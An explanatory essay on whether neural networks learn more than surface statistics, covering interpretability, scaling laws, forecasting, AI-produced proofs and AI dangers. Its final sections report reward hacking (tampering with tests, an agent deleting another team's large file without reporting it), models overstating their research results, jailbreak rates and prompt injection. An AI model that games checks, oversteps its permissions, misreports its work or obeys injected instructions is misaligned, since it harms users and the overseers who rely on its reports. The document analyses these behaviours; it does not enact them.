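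| Model | No list, English story | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 with chain of thought | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

The echo is real but tiny compared with the effect of the instruction. (A high score in the last column doesn't mean that the story makes sense, because a random jumble of the listed pairs would also score well.)

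In the next task, the models had to follow each verb with a second, irrelevant one that ended in "-qw". When the prompt stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, their median similarity fell from around 0.9 to between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the model. Verbs that occur close together in English are usually related, so the models were departing from the statistical pattern of their training text.

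The hardest task was to translate two sentences into a language made of digits and punctuation, following about 17 rules. A pronoun is 3, a 5 makes it female, a 4 makes it possessive, 8 is "cat" and 0 is a space, so "her cat" is 35408. The prompt wrote each digit as a word, so the models couldn't copy any part of the answer. Qwen3 with a chain of thought sometimes got the translation exactly right. Its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's was 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

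Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. They also gave 12 versions of the translation prompts to an n-gram model based on such collections. Its top prediction was part of the right answer for only one of the 12.

They conclude that their results refute the "strong" stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that token co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain everything language models do. That seems right for the models that did well. But Llama 3, the only one trained purely to predict text, did poorly. In the story task, it used the rare pairs hardly more often when prompted for the new language than when prompted for English. We therefore can't tell from the study whether prediction alone produced the ability or whether later training was needed. All the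 models also did worse as the output looked less like English, even though the prompt included the rules. A system that followed rules without regard to familiar patterns wouldn't get worse in this way.

### Shallow and deep mechanisms together

Beckmann and Queloz propose a framework in which such mixed results are what we should expect. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each based on a type of structure that researchers have found inside networks:

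- *Conceptual understanding* means that a model connects different descriptions of the same thing to a single feature.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* means that it connects features to represent particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* means that it has found a compact rule behind many facts, as the modular addition network did.

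Higher levels don't replace lower ones. The same model may also contain memorised passages, statistics about short sequences of words, and rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which mechanisms perform a particular task, rather than which level language models as a whole belong to.

A feature inside a network may correlate with a concept without representing it. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, but any system that predicts text about the bridge well will contain something that correlates with it. Some philosophers therefore also require a representation to play a causal role that explains why the model succeeds. When Anthropic's researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature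 affects the model's behavior.

This shows that the feature affects the output, but the test is crude. A feature that only made the model more likely to write "Golden Gate Bridge" might have had much the same effect. Swapping Texas for California is a better test, because the output is something that follows from the state rather than the state's name. Changing the Othello board is also a better test, because the model has to compute which moves are legal in the new position.

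Even if every such test succeeded, someone could still deny that the model understands anything by arguing that understanding requires consciousness or contact with the world. Beckmann and Queloz count grasping how things are connected as understanding, and the mechanistic evidence is relevant to whether the model understands only under a definition roughly like theirs. The narrower claim that the network contains only surface statistics doesn't depend on how understanding is defined.

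### How much researchers can read

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model was doing. Their copy of the model was imperfect and used the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Some interventions also worked only at unnatural strengths. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, for example, they had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength.

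Features have also turned out to be messier than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model. A feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

In December 2025, Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. This difficulty weakens the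 claim that people understand neural networks because they designed the parts, since Lindsey's team has full access to those parts.

One newer method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction suggests that the description contains the relevant information. However, the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other means. Lindsey says such tools already support some of Anthropic's monitoring but aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

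Some researchers are more optimistic. The company Goodfire announced in late 2026 that the individual units of large language models are much easier to interpret than people had thought. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, it estimated that about 90% of them have one main function (counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately). *I Can See Everything*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls this important work but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If so, fewer units matter at any moment than one might fear. But even if we know what each unit responds to, we may not know the procedure the units carry out together.

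### Which version of the claim survives

Networks trained for prediction can learn more than surface statistics, as the modular addition network and the best Othello models show. Those are toy networks, but the findings on Haiku are strong evidence that real language models can too. Changing a hidden intermediate step changed Haiku's answer in the way we would expect if it were following a procedure.

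It could also mean that surface statistics explain most of what a particular model does. Nobody has refuted this. Researchers have explained only a small and biased sample of the inner workings of large models, and even there they found shortcuts and memorised tables alongside deeper procedures. The unexplained part might be mostly shallow, or it might contain procedures that existing tools can't detect. A sceptic who says that a model answers certain questions from superficial cues, as the sepsis tool did when it relied on doctors' prescriptions, may well be right, but has to show it for that model and those questions.

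Finally, a procedure learned from data could itself be called a statistical pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, everything in their study is pattern matching. But that definition also covers adding numbers by rotating them around a circle, so the claim that networks only match patterns is then true but doesn't support any conclusion about what a network can't do.

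## Whether abilities at scale could be foreseen from the mechanism

It takes a lot of work to find out what one trained network has learned, and a forecaster has to judge networks that nobody has trained yet. The list of operations a network performs is little help, because it has hardly changed while abilities have grown enormously. In 2023 people were mocking the best language models for failing to multiply reliably, as djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The models at both dates are transformers, as far as their developers have disclosed.

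### Scaling laws

A larger network's loss on next-token prediction is easy to foresee, because it falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training text and computation. Researchers call a formula for such a curve a *scaling law*. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that these curves span a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

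Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known scaling law in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. (A later reanalysis got different constants but kept the form.)

DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla used a similar amount of computation, but with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. At these losses, Gopher typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 13.6%, and Chinchilla about 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam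 questions in 57 subjects.

The scaling law doesn't predict the exam scores, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication. An old model gives these answers a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a new one gives them a probability near 1. The loss on those tokens falls by about 6.9, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0007, so someone watching the average would not notice that the model had learned to multiply.

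*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews evidence that a model's loss predicts its performance on many tasks, although the relationship can break down when the test differs from the training text. A forecaster has to measure that relationship for each skill.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Performance stayed close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored almost zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Some techniques showed the same pattern. Asking for a chain of thought, for instance, helped only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

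The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. One team found that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower the required size too. So if an ability appeared at a certain size in one family of models, we can't assume that the next family will need to be as large.

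Emergent abilities seemed to show that nobody could foresee what a larger model would do. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these abilities, and that tasks on which current models still scored no better than chance were good candidates for further emergence.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

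| Accuracy per token | Tokens right on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The largest improvement in the table, from 0.50 to 0.80 per token, barely changes the last column. The smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 makes a new skill seem to appear suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement with size became gradual. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

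Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long string of tokens to get right. But gradual progress can also produce a jump in a multiple-choice score. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.24 to 0.27 while its probability for the best wrong option stays at 0.26, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1.

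The reply removes much of the mystery, since a score can jump without any sudden change in the network. In the modular addition network, for example, the circular method formed gradually long before the test score jumped. But some jumps remain under smoother scoring, according to Berti and colleagues. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs can end up with an ability that others lack. The average over the runs may then rise gradually even if individual runs do not.

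But a curve can be smooth without anyone having been able to predict it. To foresee the jump in the table, a forecaster would have to think of testing that task, measure accuracy per token in small models, and know how accurate a larger model would be. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, as with a phone number, which won't reach the right person if one of its ten digits is wrong.

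Repeated attempts can reveal abilities that a small test misses. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, but in 100,000 attempts it would produce about 98 correct answers. PassUntil, one of the forecasting methods that Berti and colleagues list, uses repeated attempts to detect such small success rates. Averages can also conceal opposite trends. If larger models improve on easy questions and temporarily get worse on hard ones, the overall score may not move until they improve on the hard questions too.

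Lewis raises a more basic difficulty in *General capability* (2026). AI capability has no unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Going from 80% to 90% on an exam might be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 40% to 50%. Claims that AI has suddenly advanced or stalled therefore depend partly on the choice of scale.

### Forecasts of a ceiling

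The developers of GPT-3 provide a clear case of predicting a limit from a model's design. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training task, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without such a change. GPT-3's developers knew the mechanism as well as anyone and had a specific failure to explain, but they suspected the design when the main problem was the model's size.

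In August 2024, the University of Bath announced that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. If the forecast covers whatever developers would do with the technology, including how they would train it, it failed within about two years. People who relied on the announcement needed a forecast that broad, because the university also told the public that such models would remain safe. If the forecast covers only growth, it may still be correct. Developers now also reward models for correct solutions and let them write long chains of thought, and growth alone might not have been enough. Berti and colleagues treat the resulting systems as a new class.

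Some limits that people observed in models were real at the time. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, hadn't made a single new discovery. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes him to show how recently this view was common. It suggests that models may have begun to make discoveries because developers started training them on checked results as well as human text.

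Experts in the subject did not do reliably better. In December 2025, Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reported the mathematician Terence Tao's forecast that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years. That forecast now looks very good. But in October 2026, 35 days before the Riemann proof was announced, Tao said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects this and other predictions. The forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05%.

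Even people with detailed knowledge of the models or the mathematics have misjudged the limits of neural networks. We can't use a list of these mistakes to estimate how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember the failed predictions better than the correct ones.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress compares models with people on software tasks. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

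chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a person and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

In METR's measurements, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take about two hours for skilled people who are new to the project. The model may take more or less time, and it may not be able to do all such tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

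The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

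Even if the 27-hour figure is off by that much, it is hard to reconcile with the forecast from Bath. A programming job of that length requires many decisions that depend on earlier ones, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by complex reasoning. But these tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

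### Proofs of open problems

A model may do well on an exam because it has already seen the questions. Memorisation is much less likely to explain a proof of an open problem, because no proof had been published.

Many of the recent proofs are also in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Nobody needs to read all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people do have to make sure that the checking program works and that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared their full confidence in the result a day after its release, as Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof*. The woman in the title, who says she is a physics graduate student, kept insisting that the code didn't prove the hypothesis, but experts found nothing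 wrong with the code.

Checking the proof provides strong evidence because the result doesn't depend on how anyone describes the proof's author. Someone can still believe that language models only recombine text, but must then accept that recombining text can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A valid proof doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who announced the Riemann proof, says he guided Claude to the right setting and that it then far outpaced him near the end. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is better evidence of what a model can do alone. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems, mostly from a single prompt, and OpenAI published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.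 Each took on average as much computation as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives the number as 127. The blog post *Slopocalypse* says that some of the proofs are wrong and questions whether the Lean checks can be trusted. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts by the time of Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), which says that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if the checks work.

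A proof can pass a check and still prove the wrong statement if someone translated the question into Lean incorrectly. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes this problem on a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open questions. The website lists proofs of mistranslated questions separately. The risk is greatest for obscure questions that few people have examined and smallest for famous ones such as the Riemann hypothesis.

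The analysis by djbinder ranks problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI doesn't mainly search for counterexamples, which could succeed through speed and luck.

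More than nine in ten of the problems in OpenAI's trial had no published result, and the company hasn't said which ones. The network's operations were the same for the successes and the failures, so no one could have predicted from a description of those operations which problems it would solve.

### Research without a quick check

Models have done much worse at some kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models that could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results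 are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the tasks are close to those AI would have to perform to improve itself without people.

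METR's November tests suggest the same. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers have more detailed evidence from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

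The usual explanation for this unevenness is that developers can easily reward a model for a correct proof or a program that passes its tests, but not for a good choice of research question. This fits much of the evidence but doesn't fully explain Epoch AI's result, since developers can measure whether a training method is better. The cost of feedback may matter too, because trying out a training method takes an expensive experiment, unlike checking a step in a proof. Both explanations concern how developers train and test the models, not the arithmetic inside them.

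Past trends aren't a safe guide to these limits either. In August 2026, METR found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and that mathematics had probably sped up, but saw no clear acceleration in seven measures of progress on algorithms. One was the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best proved limit by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, about 50 times as large a change. (The new method isn't practical yet.)

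### Forecasts of rapid growth

The mechanism doesn't support optimistic forecasts any better than pessimistic ones. The universal approximation theorem, for example, doesn't show that a large enough model will eventually do any job, because it doesn't cover what training will find or how much data and computation training will need.

Most serious forecasts of rapid progress extrapolate trends instead, and they have a mixed record too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. By contrast, a METR researcher writes in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that forecasts they made for the year in mid-January already seemed much too conservative in February.

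The most ambitious forecasts have done badly. In August 2026, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki suggested that AI might settle at least a million conjectures and open problems by the end of the year, including 99% of current questions. Nothing close to that had happened by early December. The original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, as measured on a scale like METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger in real work. By his estimate, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap also comes from whose time is counted, since an expert who knows the code may finish a task up to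 ten times as fast as the people METR employs.

Some bold predictions did come true. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won with less than six weeks to spare. An early 2026 forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward took up a large share of computing budgets. In November 2026, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet arrived.

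## Which dangers depend on more than the mechanism

The harm a neural network can do depends partly on what surrounds it, and the requirements differ from one danger to the next.

### From prediction to control

Suppose a language model is trained only to predict text, including many gardeners' logs. Every ten minutes, a gardener records the greenhouse temperature and then writes "open" or "shut" for the roof vent. Gardeners open the vent above 20°C and shut it otherwise, so the model learns to predict "open" after 27 and "shut" after 15. These predictions don't affect any greenhouse if they are only displayed on a screen.

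Now suppose someone writes a short program that sends the model's word to the motor of a real vent, waits ten minutes, and adds the new thermometer reading to the text. In that time, an open vent cools the greenhouse by 3 degrees, and a shut one lets it warm by 2.

| Reading (°C) | 27 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next word | open | open | open | shut | shut | open | shut |

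From then on the temperature stays between 18 and 22. A greenhouse that started at 10 would warm up to the same range, and if the program once picked the wrong word, the model would correct the error after the next reading. Although the model is only predicting the next word of a log, the whole system produces the same result from different starting points, which is what engineers mean by control. Nobody had to give it a desire to keep the greenhouse warm. If the program sent the model's words to a computer's command line instead of a vent, the same kind of loop could delete files.

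Feedback also makes long tasks easier. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will usually make a mistake in a 20-step task. But if it can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task about 95%. This works only when the agent can detect and undo the mistake, as it can with a failed test but not with a sent email.

Lin suggests asking which tasks a system can reliably perform and, separately, what kind of agency we are attributing to it. The greenhouse system can reliably perform one task, and we can predict what it will do without attributing any beliefs or desires to it.

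### Errors that people trust

Anyone who holds the deflationary view should expect chatbots to give wrong answers that sound right. Next-token prediction rewards text that resembles a good answer, and one wrong date in a fluent paragraph adds little to the average loss. Researchers could measure such mistakes during the American midterm elections of November 2026.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put real voters' questions to seven major chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude told a voter in Michigan that the registration deadlines were later than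 they really were.

In another test, by the startup Forum AI, nearly 40% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Two of its examples look like the work of surface statistics. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week too late. November 3 was election day, and presumably the date that appears most often in text about voting that year. Claude called the congressman Don Davis a former school superintendent, confusing him with someone else. That is an easy mistake for a system that associates words with a common name. (These explanations are guesses, since nobody has traced what happened inside the models.)

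The deflationary view doesn't predict how much the chatbots differed. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its interface for programmers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results. All of these products rely on language models, so the differences probably come from how the companies trained the models, what instructions they gave them and how well the products look up current information. Looking up information can also introduce errors, because campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat.

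A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot one question about how to vote. If 5.9% of the answers are misleading, 59,000 people receive one. In a survey that UA.News cites, 40% of respondents trusted such tools on when, where and how to vote. If the same share of the 59,000 act on the misleading answer without checking it, that is 23,600 people.

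Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce the share of users who are misled, because people check a good tool less often. If errors fall from 10% to 5% of answers while the share of users who never check rises from 20% to 50%, the share misled rises from 2% to 2.5%.

An AI's answer can mislead without containing a false statement. The political scientist Yamil Velez warns in Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) that an answer can seem clear and logical but leave out something the voter would care about. Marketplace's reporter found that Claude had summarized a California ballot measure as giving candidates more funding choices, when he thought it was about the influence of big money.

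NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert said that a teacher would be ecstatic if students did as well with a search engine. The harm depends on how chatbots compare with the other sources people would use. Still, an official election website would have given the Michigan voter the right deadline.

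### Misuse

Misuse requires a capable tool and a user with bad intentions, so the AI doesn't need bad intentions of its own. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked" rise in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as attackers delegating more to machines. The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, which companies originally wanted for testing their own defences. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK) explains that such a framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The model plans a step, examines the result and adapts the next attempt, as in the greenhouse loop.

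Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that the AI tools exploited familiar weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The NCSC's annual review found no case in which AI had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*.

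A familiar attack does more damage when it takes little effort to repeat, even if a sceptic can fairly say that such attacks are what one would expect from machines that recombine what they have read. Suppose one organisation in 1,000 has left a password exposed on the internet, and a person needs an hour to check each organisation. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year will find about two. A program that checks one organisation a minute, day and night, will find more than 500 in a year without inventing a new technique.

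The tools' mistakes don't protect victims much either. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, in which an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A security specialist said that someone with no ransomware skills could have run it. Another analyst noticed that the agent may have hallucinated the bitcoin address and had encrypted the data in a way that made it unrecoverable. If so, the attacker would never have received the ransom, and a victim who paid it would have got nothing back.

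The NCSC's finding about novelty covers only the attacks it has seen, and the newest models can do more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Given only an objective, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour.

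The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

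Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The security startup Gray Swan tests these refusals and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. On requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 24 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who also detects and blocks people who keep trying can therefore prevent much misuse without changing the model.

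In *prompt injection*, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read. The mechanism helps explain why this works. The user's request and the web page reach the network as tokens in the same sequence, attention can draw on all of them, and a standard transformer has no separate channel for instructions. But the success rate varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that within 15 attacks, Gray Swan's testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. So developers can do a lot to reduce a weakness that the design creates.

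Public debate often confuses misuse of AI with loss of control over it. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK reports that he used the attack to reinforce his warning that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Nobody has disclosed who was responsible. But if the tools did what criminals intended, humans were in control throughout, and the remedy is better security.

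### Behaviour against instructions

An agent can also do things that neither its developer nor its user wants. Training that rewards the wrong thing can cause this without any malice.

Suppose the greenhouse system has a robot arm, and its developer rewards the system during training whenever the thermometer reads 20°C. The system can earn the reward by putting the thermometer in a bucket of water at 20°C, even if the plants freeze. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, including this one. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

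Cheating can spread quickly through training. In a simple model, a network attempts a hard programming problem many times and cheats in 1% of its attempts, for example by altering the test that checks its answer. Honest attempts pass the test 10% of the time, and cheating attempts pass 90% of the time. The developer then trains the network to imitate the attempts that passed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 9 of the 10 cheats and 99 of the 990 honest attempts pass, so cheats make up about 8% of what the network is trained to imitate. That share rises to 45% after a second round and 88% after a third.

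In this calculation, cheating spreads because it passes more often than honest work. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, cheating would slowly die out. So we should expect models to learn to cheat mainly from problems they can't yet solve and whose checks are easy to fool. Real training is more complicated, and developers try to detect and penalise cheating, but the calculation doesn't assume that the model has a motive to cheat.

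Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Deleting a very large file is an effective way to free up space, so the agent need not have been hostile to the other team.

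The table combines rates from Gray Swan and iAfrica.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

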